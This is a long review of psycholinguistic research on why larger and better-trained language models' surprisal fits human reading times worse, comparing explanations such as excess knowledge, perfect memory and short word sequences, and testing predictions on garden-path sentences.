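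Shain, Meister and colleagues found the reversal while studying the shape of the surprisal effect in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They compared an n-gram model, a grammar-based model, the smallest GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 on six English datasets, including GECO, Provo and a version of Natural Stories in which people choose each next word over a distractor. GPT-2 fitted best overall, and significantly better than every model except GPT-J, although GPT-3 has more than 1,000 times as many parameters. The regressions allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time, so GPT-3's worse fit was not merely the result of assuming a straight line. GPT-3's surprisals still improved on the baseline, but by less than GPT-2's.

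Gruteke Klein and colleagues made the widest comparison of fully trained models, using OneStop. They took 30 models from eight families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured their perplexity on OneStop's own 30 articles. Models with lower perplexity fit reading times worse in ordinary reading, rereading and information seeking. The best fit came from Pythia-70m, at the bottom of the size range. Their baseline included word frequency and they predicted first-pass durations, whereas Oh and Schuler left frequency out and used go-past durations for Dundee. Inverse scaling in English therefore doesn't depend on either of those choices.

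Outside English, the evidence for a decline is less consistent. Haller and colleagues found that surprisal from larger models predicted their German readers' times less well, but they did not find this for contextual entropy. *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling* (de Varda and Marelli, 2023) compared four sizes of the multilingual model XGLM, from 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters, on ten languages in MECO. The smallest model fitted first fixations best and first-pass duration slightly better than the others, while the second smallest fitted total duration best on average. Four models provide only weak evidence about the shape of the trend, but the results suggest that a moderately larger model may help with measures that include rereading.

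### A peak at about two billion tokens

*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) examines where the decline begins and whether model size or training text causes it, which studies of finished models can't show. It uses Pythia, a series of eight English models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and published copies saved during training. Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, so a copy saved after 1,000 steps was trained on about 2.1 billion.

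Most of the models fit both Natural Stories and Dundee best after 1,000 training steps, when size made no systematic difference. The fit then got worse with further training, and after all 143,000 steps, the larger the model, the worse it fit. Size therefore matters mainly because the fit of larger models worsens more once they have seen enough text.

Oh and Schuler then trained eight more models, the largest the same size as the smallest Pythia. The two largest again fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, while the fit of some smaller ones peaked at around 2,000 steps and then held steady. After 10,000 steps, a model with two layers fitted best. Smaller models fitted worse because they were too limited to learn what readers know, and larger ones fitted worse even though they predicted text better.

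The figure of two billion tokens is approximate because Pythia's developers saved copies of the models after 512, 1,000 and 2,000 steps but none in between. A peak recorded at 1,000 steps could therefore lie anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens. Oh and Schuler add that including word frequency in the baseline might shift the peak. Two billion tokens is also more than ten times the amount of language a typical English-speaking child has experienced by the age of 12, which Oh and Linzen estimate at 100 million words at most.

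### One curve

If fit peaks after roughly two billion tokens, studies of models with less training text should find that better next-word predictors fit reading times better. Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*. They trained 104 transformers on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, some on as little as a million tokens, and used each model's surprisal and its uncertainty about the next word to predict first-pass durations from MECO. Models that predicted the next word better fit the durations significantly better in every language except Finnish and German.

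This is sometimes cited as evidence against the reversal, but Wilcox and colleagues point out that their best models are far weaker than the ones that show it. Their models were also trained on less text. In their related study of eleven languages, they list 1.97 billion tokens for the English part of this Wikipedia collection, 883 million for German and 48 million for Turkish. Even the models with the most training text therefore stop at about the amount where Pythia's fit to reading times peaks.

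The next table sets each study's largest training text beside its result. The figures for GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo are estimates.

| Study | Most training text | Effect of better prediction on fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues, English | 42 million tokens | Better |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues, English | 114 million tokens | Better |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues, Japanese | 146 million tokens | Better, then worse |
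| Goodkind and Bicknell | 0.8 billion words | Better |
| Wilcox and colleagues, 13 languages | About 2 billion tokens | Better in 11 languages |
| Oh and Schuler, three families | 15 billion (GPT-2), 180 billion (OPT), 247 billion (GPT-Neo) | Worse within each family |
| Oh and Schuler, Pythia | 300 billion tokens | Better, then worse |

Among models trained on about two billion tokens or fewer, better prediction went with better fit to reading times, except in Japanese, where the trend reversed, and in Finnish and German, where there was no significant trend. For every model family in the table trained on much more text, better prediction went with worse fit by the end of training.

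For the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora, Oh and Linzen plot each language model's gain over the baseline in fit to reading times against the average log probability it gives to the correct next word. In both plots, the gain rises to a maximum and then falls as prediction improves. Models of different sizes follow the same curve, as they did in the Pythia study's plot of fit against the logarithm of perplexity.

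The plots are persuasive evidence that the early and late studies don't contradict each other, but they aren't independent confirmation because they reproduce an earlier analysis on the same two corpora. One curve also can't hold for every model family, because OPT models predict words better than GPT-2 models of similar size and also fit reading times better. The curve describes what happens when a particular kind of model grows or trains for longer.

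### Three Chinese corpora, three outcomes

The Chinese study by Zhu and colleagues is the hardest test of this picture, because it follows five model sizes through training on three corpora and includes word frequency and spillover in the baseline. The table gives total gains in log-likelihood, averaged over the later part of training.

| Corpus and measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
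| GECO-CN, first-pass | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN, total | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, first-pass | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP, total | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, first-pass | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO, total | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On GECO-CN, whose text is a novel, each increase in model size improves the fit to reading times, although the last adds little. On the news articles of HKP, small and middle-sized models fit best. On MECO's encyclopedia-style texts, the largest model improves the fit less than a third as much as the smallest does. All three comparisons use the same models, trained on the same text, so neither the models nor their training text can explain why the results differ.

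The position of the peak varies just as much. The next table shows how many tokens the largest model had seen when its fit was best and, in brackets, how much of its gain in fit it had lost by the end of training.

| Corpus | First fixation | First-pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 18.4 billion (1%) | 13.5 billion (1%) | 13.5 billion (3%) |
| HKP | 0.17 billion (41%) | 1.2 billion (27%) | 2.5 billion (24%) |
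| MECO | 0.17 billion (76%) | 0.17 billion (84%) | 0.17 billion (85%) |

The peak for total duration on HKP is close to the English figure of two billion tokens, but the others range from less than a tenth of that to about nine times as much. The GECO-CN peaks are slight, since the fit levels off after 1 to 4 billion tokens and then hardly changes. The two-billion figure therefore describes Pythia's results on Natural Stories and Dundee, not human reading in general. The early peaks on MECO also make the Japanese downturn, in models trained on at most 146 million tokens, seem less unusual.

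Zhu and colleagues can't say what makes GECO-CN different. It is the only narrative among the three, but it differs in other ways too, such as being the least predictable to a separate language model. Genre alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the English corpus Natural Stories includes short stories and shows a clear decline. MECO also doesn't always produce an early peak. The smaller models that Wilcox and colleagues trained on Wikipedia generally fitted English MECO better with more training text, up to two billion tokens.

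### Does the architecture matter?

Early studies suggested that LSTMs were poor models of readers. The reason might have been recurrence itself, because an LSTM keeps a running summary of the earlier words instead of the words themselves.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared two newer recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, with Pythia transformers of similar size, from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters. All 14 models were trained on the same English text, which removes the most common confound in such comparisons. Six of the twelve datasets contained reading times, from self-paced reading, eye-tracking and the word-choice task. The other six recorded the N400, a brain response that larger models have generally predicted better, unlike reading times.

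Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the new recurrent models predict human language processing as well as transformers of similar size, and sometimes better. The LSTMs' poor results are therefore not evidence against recurrent models in general. For reading times, they describe earlier comparisons of the two architectures as mixed, with the better one depending partly on the measure. No architecture is clearly best, and ranking architectures from one corpus is as risky as ranking model sizes that way.

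### Which models have researchers tested?

The best evidence comes from series of models that differ only in size and amount of training. The English series range from well under 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with up to 300 billion training tokens. The Chinese series go up to only 1.4 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. For most other languages, there are only small models or a handful of finished ones.

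Above 12 billion parameters, researchers have tested only finished models. The three largest OPT models they ran, with 13, 30 and 66 billion parameters, differ mainly in size, but models from different families also differ in training text. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters. Oh and Schuler left out the 175-billion-parameter OPT because they lacked the computing power to run it. GPT-3 is the largest model in these comparisons and the only one available solely as a commercial service. The newest families tested, such as Mistral and Gemma, date from 2023 and early 2024, so the studies provide no direct evidence about the leading systems of the past two years.

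Models are now trained on far more text than the curves cover. Oh and Linzen estimate that Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on up to 15 trillion words, at least fifty times as much as Pythia. With that much more training, the fit might keep getting worse, or it might level off, as it did for the smallest Pythia model after about 17 billion tokens.

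## Why does the fit get worse as models improve?

A better language model's surprisals could fit reading times worse because the model predicts words that readers can't, or because reading times depend on less of the context than the model uses. Researchers have proposed mechanisms of both kinds and tested them mainly by altering the model and checking whether the fit recovers. They have rarely measured what readers knew or remembered.

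### Too much knowledge

Oh and Linzen consider the sentence *Elvis Presley was born in the city of …*, where the next word is *Tupelo*. Readers who know where Presley was born should expect the word and read it quickly, but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it, and for them *Tupelo* is one of many possible cities. A large model's training text very probably includes the fact, and some models can reproduce a passage after only a few exposures.

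Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives *Tupelo* a probability of 1/2, while a reader who doesn't know the fact gives it 1/4,096. The word then has 1 bit of surprisal for the model and 12 for the reader. If each bit adds 3 ms of reading time, a regression that uses the model's surprisal will underestimate the reading time by 33 ms.

One passage in the Provo corpus continues with the name *Carrington*. Oh and Linzen found that Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including Carrington. They expect a similar mismatch between models and readers with idioms such as *spill the beans*, because a model can store far more of them than any one person can, and with documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models can memorise but most people don't.

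The main evidence comes from errors in the regressions' predicted reading times. In their study of 17 models, Oh and Schuler subtracted each predicted time from the observed one and looked for kinds of word on which the larger models did worse. The predicted times were too short for names, other nouns and adjectives, and the shortfall grew with model size. The predicted times were too long for function words such as modal verbs and conjunctions. A regression's errors average out to about zero, so if its predictions are too short for some words, they must be too long for others. In 2024, Oh, Yue and Schuler found that larger models also underpredict the reading times of rare words in general.

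Oh and Linzen describe a 2026 study in which Škrjanec and Demberg trained language models on specialised text such as biology and physics textbooks. This training improved the fit to readers with expertise in the subject up to a point, but too much made it worse. This would be expected if the fit depends on how closely a model's knowledge matches the reader's. However, heavy training on a narrow set of texts can also distort a model's probabilities for ordinary words, so factual knowledge may not be the only cause of the decline.

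The error analysis also has a weakness, because the baseline in the 17-model study didn't include word frequency. Surprisal therefore had to account for the effects of rarity as well as context. Small models may capture rarity better because their probabilities stay closer to word frequencies. A large model could then underpredict reading times on rare words even if the readers knew every fact in its training text. The missing predictor can't explain the whole decline, since Gruteke Klein and colleagues also found a decline with frequency in the baseline. But it may have exaggerated the underprediction for nouns and names.

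Oh and Schuler attribute most of the decline to the amount of training text. This is consistent with the knowledge explanation but doesn't establish it. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that training on less text changes a model's probabilities in many ways, not only by preventing it from memorising facts.

### Too little forgetting

A transformer builds its representation of each word from a weighted average of its representations of the words so far, a step called attention, and the earlier representations don't fade. In an example from Oh and Linzen, a text mentions *onions* twice, thousands of words apart. A transformer can use the first mention to predict the second, whereas someone reading a long Russian novel may forget a minor character's name. Names and topics recur in most texts, so perfect recall lowers the model's surprisal on many words that readers still find hard to predict.

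If this causes the decline, weakening the model's memory should improve the fit. In 2022, Kuribayashi and colleagues reported that language models fit reading times in English and Japanese better when given only a few recent words of context. But later, Kajikawa and colleagues' study of English and the study of Spanish both generally found a better fit with longer contexts.

De Varda and Marelli tried a gentler change in 2024. Before a transformer converts its attention scores into weights, their method multiplies each score by 1 − α and adds a bonus of α × e^(−λ × distance), where distance is the number of tokens back from the current one. They reported that this made GPT-2's surprisals fit reading times better, and they chose α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86 because those settings gave the best fit to reading times in Provo. In the formula as given in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves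 Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024), these settings give the current token a bonus of 0.37 and the token before it about 10⁻³⁶ times as much. All earlier tokens therefore get practically no bonus, however recent they are, so the settings don't produce gradual forgetting. They also shrink the differences between the original scores by 37 percent, which spreads attention more evenly over the context.

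Clark and colleagues compared this method with ALiBi, which subtracts *m* × distance from each attention score. Attention then exponentiates the scores, so the subtraction multiplies each token's weight by e^(−*m* × distance). Their small transformers had two layers, each with four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) whose values of *m* were 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. For a token 20 positions back, the multiplier is 0.007 in the first head and 0.92 in the last. The first head therefore uses almost nothing beyond the last few words, while the last can use nearly all of the earlier text.

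When the researchers added either method to a model they had already trained, the total fit over six corpora got worse. Training a model with ALiBi from the start, on about two billion tokens, raised the total log-likelihood by more than 400 nats over the unmodified model. This gain was statistically significant but small, averaging about 0.0005 nats over some 732,000 reading times. Training with de Varda and Marelli's method brought no such gain.

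Bu and colleagues, who include Clark, made a broader comparison in August 2026, using five kinds of attention, two model sizes and three sets of training text with 10 million to two billion tokens. No memory constraint fit reading times significantly better than ordinary attention in any of the six combinations of size and text. ALiBi fit slightly better in two combinations, both with four-layer models, but the difference was not significant. It fit worse in two-layer models, the size used in the earlier study. Restricting each layer to a window of two, three or five tokens made the fit significantly worse in every combination.

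The highest-ranked constraints depend on which words come between an earlier word and the current one, not only on how far apart they are. In one of them, the forgetting gate, the model learns to give each token a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies an earlier token's attention weight by the values of all the tokens that have followed it, so some words reduce attention to the previous context more than others. This resembles theories in which people lose track of a word because later words interfere with it. Constraints of this type ranked first in five of the six combinations, but their lead over ordinary attention could be due to chance.

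*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, by Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron, reports the opposite of what the forgetting explanation predicts. They trained transformers on 10 or 100 million words of BabyLM's text, with attention that faded with distance beyond the ten most recent tokens. They compared each model with one that had perfect memory and the same random starting values. Fading memory made the models slightly better at predicting text and clearly better at grammar. But it lowered the total log-likelihood for Natural Stories by 176 nats with the smaller training set and by 98 with the larger one, and the fit to Dundee also fell.

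These losses don't match the knowledge explanation either. They were concentrated on rare words, but the predicted reading times for those words weren't too short, as they would have been if the model had overestimated how predictable the words were. A training set of 10 million words is also far too small to give a model more knowledge than an adult reader has. So there must be at least one other mechanism that can make a better language model fit reading times worse.

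None of these training experiments directly tests the decline in large models. They used at most about two billion tokens, which is roughly where Pythia's fit peaks. Among Bu and colleagues' models, those with lower perplexity still fitted better (r = −0.92). Forgetting may help only after a model has learned to use distant context. Testing this would require training models with and without a memory constraint on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

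Models may also learn to copy at that stage. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word sequence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, link the decline to a point fairly early in training when such heads suddenly appear, along with heads that follow grammatical relations. A barely trained transformer already stores the whole context but can't yet copy from it, which would explain why perfect storage does little harm to the fit at first.

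### Short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect the statistics of short word sequences. During training, a language model's probabilities first resemble plain word frequencies, then a bigram model's probabilities, then a trigram model's, and so on. If Michaelov and Levy are right, the fit to reading times should peak when the model most resembles an n-gram model, then fall as it learns to use more of the context. For Pythia, the fit and the resemblance to an n-gram model both peak at about 1,000 training steps.

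They expect this because people read quickly. Suppose a reader's eyes land on *stale* and stay for 250 ms, then take 40 ms to jump to *bread* and stay for another 250 ms. They leave *bread* 540 ms after landing on *stale*. Preparing an eye movement takes at least 110 ms, so the reader must have started preparing to leave by about 430 ms. (Michaelov and Levy put the latest moment at 450 ms.) At that point the N400, the brain's response to *stale* between about 300 and 500 ms, is still in progress, and the later responses that researchers associate with fitting a word into its sentence haven't started. The time spent on *bread* therefore can't reflect a full understanding of the sentence up to and including *stale*. A bigram prediction is possible sooner because it requires only recognising *stale*.

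This argument applies more to readers' use of the latest word than to their use of the wider context. When the reader starts preparing to leave *bread*, the word before *stale* has been available for about 290 ms longer, and earlier words for longer still. Readers could combine a good understanding of the sentence so far with shallow recognition of the latest word, and Michaelov and Levy accept that this richer context may have an effect.

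For their main test, they correlated the surprisal from each saved copy of a language model with n-gram surprisal and, separately, with average reading time. They then correlated these two sets of correlations across the copies. The table shows the results for first-pass duration. Gemstone is a set of 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and Open GPT-2 is a replication of the two smaller GPT-2 models.

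| Models | Corpus | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Across all the reading-time measures, 50 of the 54 bigram and trigram values are above 0.9. These are correlations between correlations. A value of 0.99 means that models whose surprisals resemble bigram surprisals more closely also correlate more strongly with reading times, even if the correlation with reading times is modest throughout. It doesn't mean that bigrams explain nearly all the variation in reading times. Saved copies from one training run also change gradually and together, so any other property that rises and falls at about the same time would produce a similarly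 high value.

The calculation also has no baseline predictors. Suppose that context had no effect at all, and that surprisal and reading time were related only because both depend on word frequency. In a simple linear case, we would then have

r(surprisal, time) = r(surprisal, frequency) × r(frequency, time)

Because the last term is the same for every model, a model's correlation with reading time would be exactly proportional to its correlation with frequency, and the table's unigram column would show 1. The Gemstone models come close to this, so their results can't separate bigrams from frequency. Pythia's unigram value for GECO is only 0.38, so frequency alone can't explain the pattern there. Word length could still account for part of the pattern, alone or together with frequency.

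The lack of baseline predictors might also explain another of Michaelov and Levy's results. When they correlated n-gram surprisals directly with reading times in Provo, unigrams and bigrams generally did best, and longer sequences did progressively worse. In Goodkind and Bicknell's study, longer sequences had instead given larger gains over a baseline. Michaelov and Levy point out that the earlier n-gram models used only about a billion words of text, whereas theirs used tens of billions to trillions. But a plain correlation also doesn't separate the effect of surprisal from the effect of word frequency, and this favours shorter sequences.

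*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports a more direct test, with bigram surprisal included in the baseline alongside word length and frequency. The study used eight English corpora and ten language models. Adding a language model's surprisal still improved predictions for new data in 79 of the 80 combinations of corpus and model. In 18 of 24 comparisons within a model family, the gain shrank as models grew. If context affected reading times only through bigrams, a good bigram predictor should have left almost nothing for the language models to explain. The bigram estimates came from a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles, so better ones might reduce the effect. Still, this result and the poor fit of Bu and colleagues' models with narrow attention windows both suggest that short sequences are only part of the explanation.

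### Probabilities from inner layers

A transformer passes each token through a series of layers, from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 80 in the largest models in this research. Each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary only after the last layer, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Nearly all the results described so far use these final probabilities.

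It is possible to apply the same conversion earlier. The logit lens takes the list *h* from an inner layer and treats it as if it had come from the last one:

P(next token) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(*h*))

LayerNorm puts the numbers on a standard scale, the model's own table W turns them into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Inner layers may represent information differently from the last layer, so the tuned lens first applies a linear adjustment to *h*. Its developers fit the adjustment for each layer so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Neither method uses reading times.

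*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to 30 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood with the logit lens, in thousandths of a nat per word, for each fifth of the layers. The last row is from the task where people choose each next word over a distractor.

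| Corpus and measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, first-pass | 14.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| UCL sentences, first-pass | 22.1 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 6.5 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 9.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Natural Stories, word choice | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 12.1 | 23.8 |

For ordinary reading, the last layers usually fit worst. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models fitted as well as small ones or better. The exception was the word-choice task in Natural Stories, which larger models fitted worse even with their best layers. In ten languages of MECO, the best layer also usually fitted better than the last, but larger models still fitted worse in some languages.

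Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours large models, which have more layers to choose from. If the scores of a model's layers differed only by independent noise, the best of 12 would be on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 80 about 2.4. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar scores, but Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the layers and measured their fit on the same data. To address this problem, they counted the layers that beat the best final-layer score in the same model family. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80 percent of the layers did. A lucky choice is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation, although on Dundee no layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia beat that score.

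The result shows where in a large model the probabilities fit reading times best, but not why the fit worsens in later layers. Using the best layer reduced errors most on rare and long words, for which the final layer's probabilities are often too high. Surprisals from early layers also resembled bigram surprisals, and the resemblance weakened steadily with depth. In line with the other explanations, early layers may therefore fit better because they contain less factual knowledge, use less context or stay closer to n-gram statistics.

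In November 2026, Riccio and Maturo examined the whole path from the first layer to the last. They define a word's resolution depth as the average position of the changes in its surprisal, weighted by their size:

D = Σ vᵢ × |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer *i*, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of layer *i* when the model's depth is scaled from 0 to 1. In a four-layer model, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If a word's surprisal starts at 12 bits and is 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits after the four layers, D is 0.22. If it starts at 12 bits and is 12, 11, 10 and 4 bits after them, D is 0.78. Both words end with the same surprisal, but the second word's surprisal falls much later in the model.

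Readers spent more time on words that settled late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that settled early. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the best single layer, which they chose using only the data for fitting the regression. It disappeared when they shuffled the layers. Adding it improved the fit by only 0.00026 nats per word, about 2 percent of the gain from surprisal. The size of the gain varied between corpora, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was not significant. Resolution depth therefore explains little of the decline, but it can be used to test whether the computation behind a prediction matters as well as the resulting probability.

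### Predictions that are too sharp

A model could also fit badly because it concentrates too much probability on a few words. Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to the training objective, which gives credit only for the exact word that came next. Readers' expectations are broader. Someone who doesn't know that Elvis was born in Tupelo might still find any plausible city somewhat predictable. Oh and Linzen suggest a training objective that gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, so that learning to predict *Tupelo* would also raise the probabilities of other cities.

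Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy that needs no retraining. It divides the model's token scores by a temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, if a model gives *Tupelo* 16/21, *Memphis* 4/21 and *Jackson* 1/21, setting T to 2 changes these to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the fit to reading times, but the title of their paper asks whether it does so for the "right reasons".

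The algebra shows why that is doubtful:

scaled surprisal = surprisal / T + log₂ Σ P^(1/T)

Temperature scaling divides surprisal by T and adds a term computed from every token the model considers possible. Dividing by T doesn't change the fit of a linear regression, so any improvement must come from the added term. This term is large when the model is uncertain about the next token, regardless of which token appears. Contextual entropy, another measure of uncertainty, also helps predict reading times. The term is added once for each token in a word, so a word made of three tokens gets it three times. Words with several tokens are mostly long and rare, so the method can offset the underprediction of rare words' reading times without making the model's expectations any more like a reader's.

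### How experiments could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true together. Oh and Linzen argue that large models have both too much knowledge and too good a memory, and excessive sharpness could result from either. The inner-layer results are compatible with all of the explanations. The clearest conflict is between the knowledge and forgetting explanations and a strong form of the n-gram hypothesis, which holds that first-pass durations depend almost entirely on short word sequences. If the knowledge and forgetting explanations are right, a model with the reader's knowledge and memory should predict reading times well, because readers use what they know and remember. If the strong n-gram hypothesis is right, giving a model human knowledge and memory would help only by making its surprisals more like those of an n-gram model.

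Existing reading corpora can't settle this because their texts don't vary knowledge or memory independently. Oh and Linzen, who call the current evidence observational and preliminary, propose two kinds of experiment. To test knowledge, researchers would record reading times for sentences about real people and places, then use a questionnaire to find out which facts each participant knew. To test memory, they would write texts that require readers to recall a list of items or a character's name, and vary the length of the list, the item's position in it and the amount of text before the next mention.

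The explanations predict different first-pass durations in these experiments:

| Explanation | *Tupelo*, for readers who know the fact and readers who don't | A repeated name, as the gap since its last mention grows |
|---|---|---|
| Too much knowledge | Faster for those who know it | No specific prediction |
| Too little forgetting | No specific prediction | Slower, while the model's surprisal hardly changes |
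| Short word sequences | About the same for both | About the same at every gap |

The words just before *Tupelo* or the repeated name must stay the same so that bigram and trigram surprisal don't change. Otherwise, a different preceding word could cause a slowdown after a longer gap. A difference only in go-past duration would still be compatible with the n-gram hypothesis, because Michaelov and Levy focus on first-pass duration and readers may use their knowledge later, when they reread.

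Researchers could make matching changes to the language model. Oh and Linzen suggest using model-editing techniques, which normally correct a model's factual mistakes, to remove facts that most readers don't know. If excess knowledge causes the poor fit, removing the fact about Elvis from a large model should improve its fit to uninformed readers at *Tupelo* and leave the fit elsewhere about the same. If the fit changed throughout the text, the editing would have altered more than that fact. Oh and Linzen also recommend testing recurrent networks, which have to compress the earlier text, and transformers whose memory fades by phrase instead of by token.

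Riccio and Maturo propose a different experiment to test resolution depth, which would vary the computation that a prediction requires while keeping the word's final probability fixed. If readers still slow down when a prediction needs more computation, then reading time depends on how the reader reached the probability, and surprisal theory's causal bottleneck is wrong. If they don't, resolution depth probably helps predict reading times only because the way a model's prediction changes across its layers gives a better estimate of the reader's expectations than the final probability does.

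## Does a good fit on ordinary text carry over to difficult sentences?

A good fit on ordinary text carries over only in part. When a sentence has a misleading structure, language models' surprisals roughly predict how much longer readers stay on the critical word before moving on, but not how often they go back or how long they spend rereading.

A language model's fit to ordinary text provides little evidence about how well it predicts reading times on difficult sentences, because difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text. In the earlier worked example, surprisal removed 50 ms² of a total variance of 2,500 ms², for a delta R-squared of 0.02. Suppose that text has 10,000 words, and that on two of them readers realize they have misread the sentence's structure and take 64 ms longer than the regression predicts. A language model that predicted both slowdowns perfectly would remove another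 2 × 64² / 10,000, or about 0.8 ms², which would raise its delta R-squared from 0.0200 to 0.0203. If there were instead a single slowdown of 200 ms, predicting it perfectly would raise the score only to 0.0216.

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. A second problem they point out is that much of what makes ordinary words slow to read has nothing to do with grammar. In the ordinary sentences of their experiment, a regression with only word length, frequency and position predicted the differences in reading time between words almost as well as regressions that also included surprisal.

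### Predicting the slowdown in advance

The alternative is to write difficult sentences on purpose and pair each with an easier version. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, give this pair:

- *Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset …*
- *Even though the girl phoned, the instructor was very upset …*

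Without the comma, readers tend to assume that the girl phoned the instructor, which leaves *was* without a subject. The comma prevents this misreading. The extra time readers spend on *was very upset* in the first version is called the garden-path effect. Since the words are the same in both versions, their length and frequency can't explain the effect.

Participants read such sentences mixed with ordinary ones, called fillers. The analyst fits a regression to the fillers alone to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applies that rate to the difficult sentences. If *was* has 4 more bits of surprisal without the comma, and each bit adds 2 ms, the predicted garden-path effect is 8 ms.

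This test is harder than the usual one, in which the analyst fits and tests the regression on the same kind of text. Here the analyst estimates the coefficients from easy sentences and uses them to predict reading times for difficult ones. According to surprisal theory, this should work because each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in every sentence.

Van Schijndel and Linzen used existing self-paced reading times for three types of garden-path sentence, and Huang and colleagues collected new ones for the same three types. In the table, bracketed words and commas appear only in the easier version of each sentence. The last column shows how often Huang and colleagues' participants correctly answered a question about the ambiguity, with the figure for the easier version in brackets.

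| Missing from the difficult version | Example from Huang and colleagues | Slowdown, van Schijndel and Linzen | Slowdown, Huang and colleagues | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *who was* | *The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm* | 22 ms | 202 ms | 44% (78%) |
| A comma | *When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm* | 28 ms | 150 ms | 37% (63%) |
| *that* | *The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm* | 15 ms | 64 ms | 79% (87%) |

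The first column of slowdowns is an average over three words, starting with the one that reveals the structure. The second column gives the slowdown at the word right after that one, where the effect was largest.

Van Schijndel and Linzen had data from 224 people for the sentences missing a comma or *that*, and from 73 for those missing *who was*. They took surprisals from two LSTMs, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue, in case Wikipedia's long sentences had made difficult structures seem too probable. Each bit of surprisal added about 2 ms of reading time in total, spread over the following words. At that rate, the 28 ms effect of leaving out the comma would require about 14 more bits of surprisal at the critical word, making it some 16,000 times less probable than with the comma.

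The predicted slowdowns were far too small for all three types. They were also in the wrong order, since both LSTMs predicted a slightly larger effect for a missing *that* than for a missing comma. A different conversion factor couldn't correct the order, because it would scale all the predictions equally.

Two checks ruled out simple defects in the models. Both LSTMs regularly gave words in the filler sentences more than 18 bits of surprisal, so they could assign very low probabilities. The Wikipedia model's predictions also reflected the ambiguity. After an opening like *Even though the girl phoned the instructor*, it favoured a preposition or a punctuation mark, both of which fit the wrong reading. With a comma after *phoned*, it favoured a verb.

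Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 people. Each person read 40 fillers and 52 experimental sentences, with only four from any one condition, because people get used to a construction they see repeatedly. This limit may be why the slowdowns were so much larger than in the earlier data. For the sentences missing *who was*, readers slowed down by 202 ms, about 30 times the slowdown predicted from the surprisals of an LSTM (6.6 ms) or the smallest GPT-2 (7.1 ms). For the sentences missing *that*, the slowdown was ten times the predicted one.

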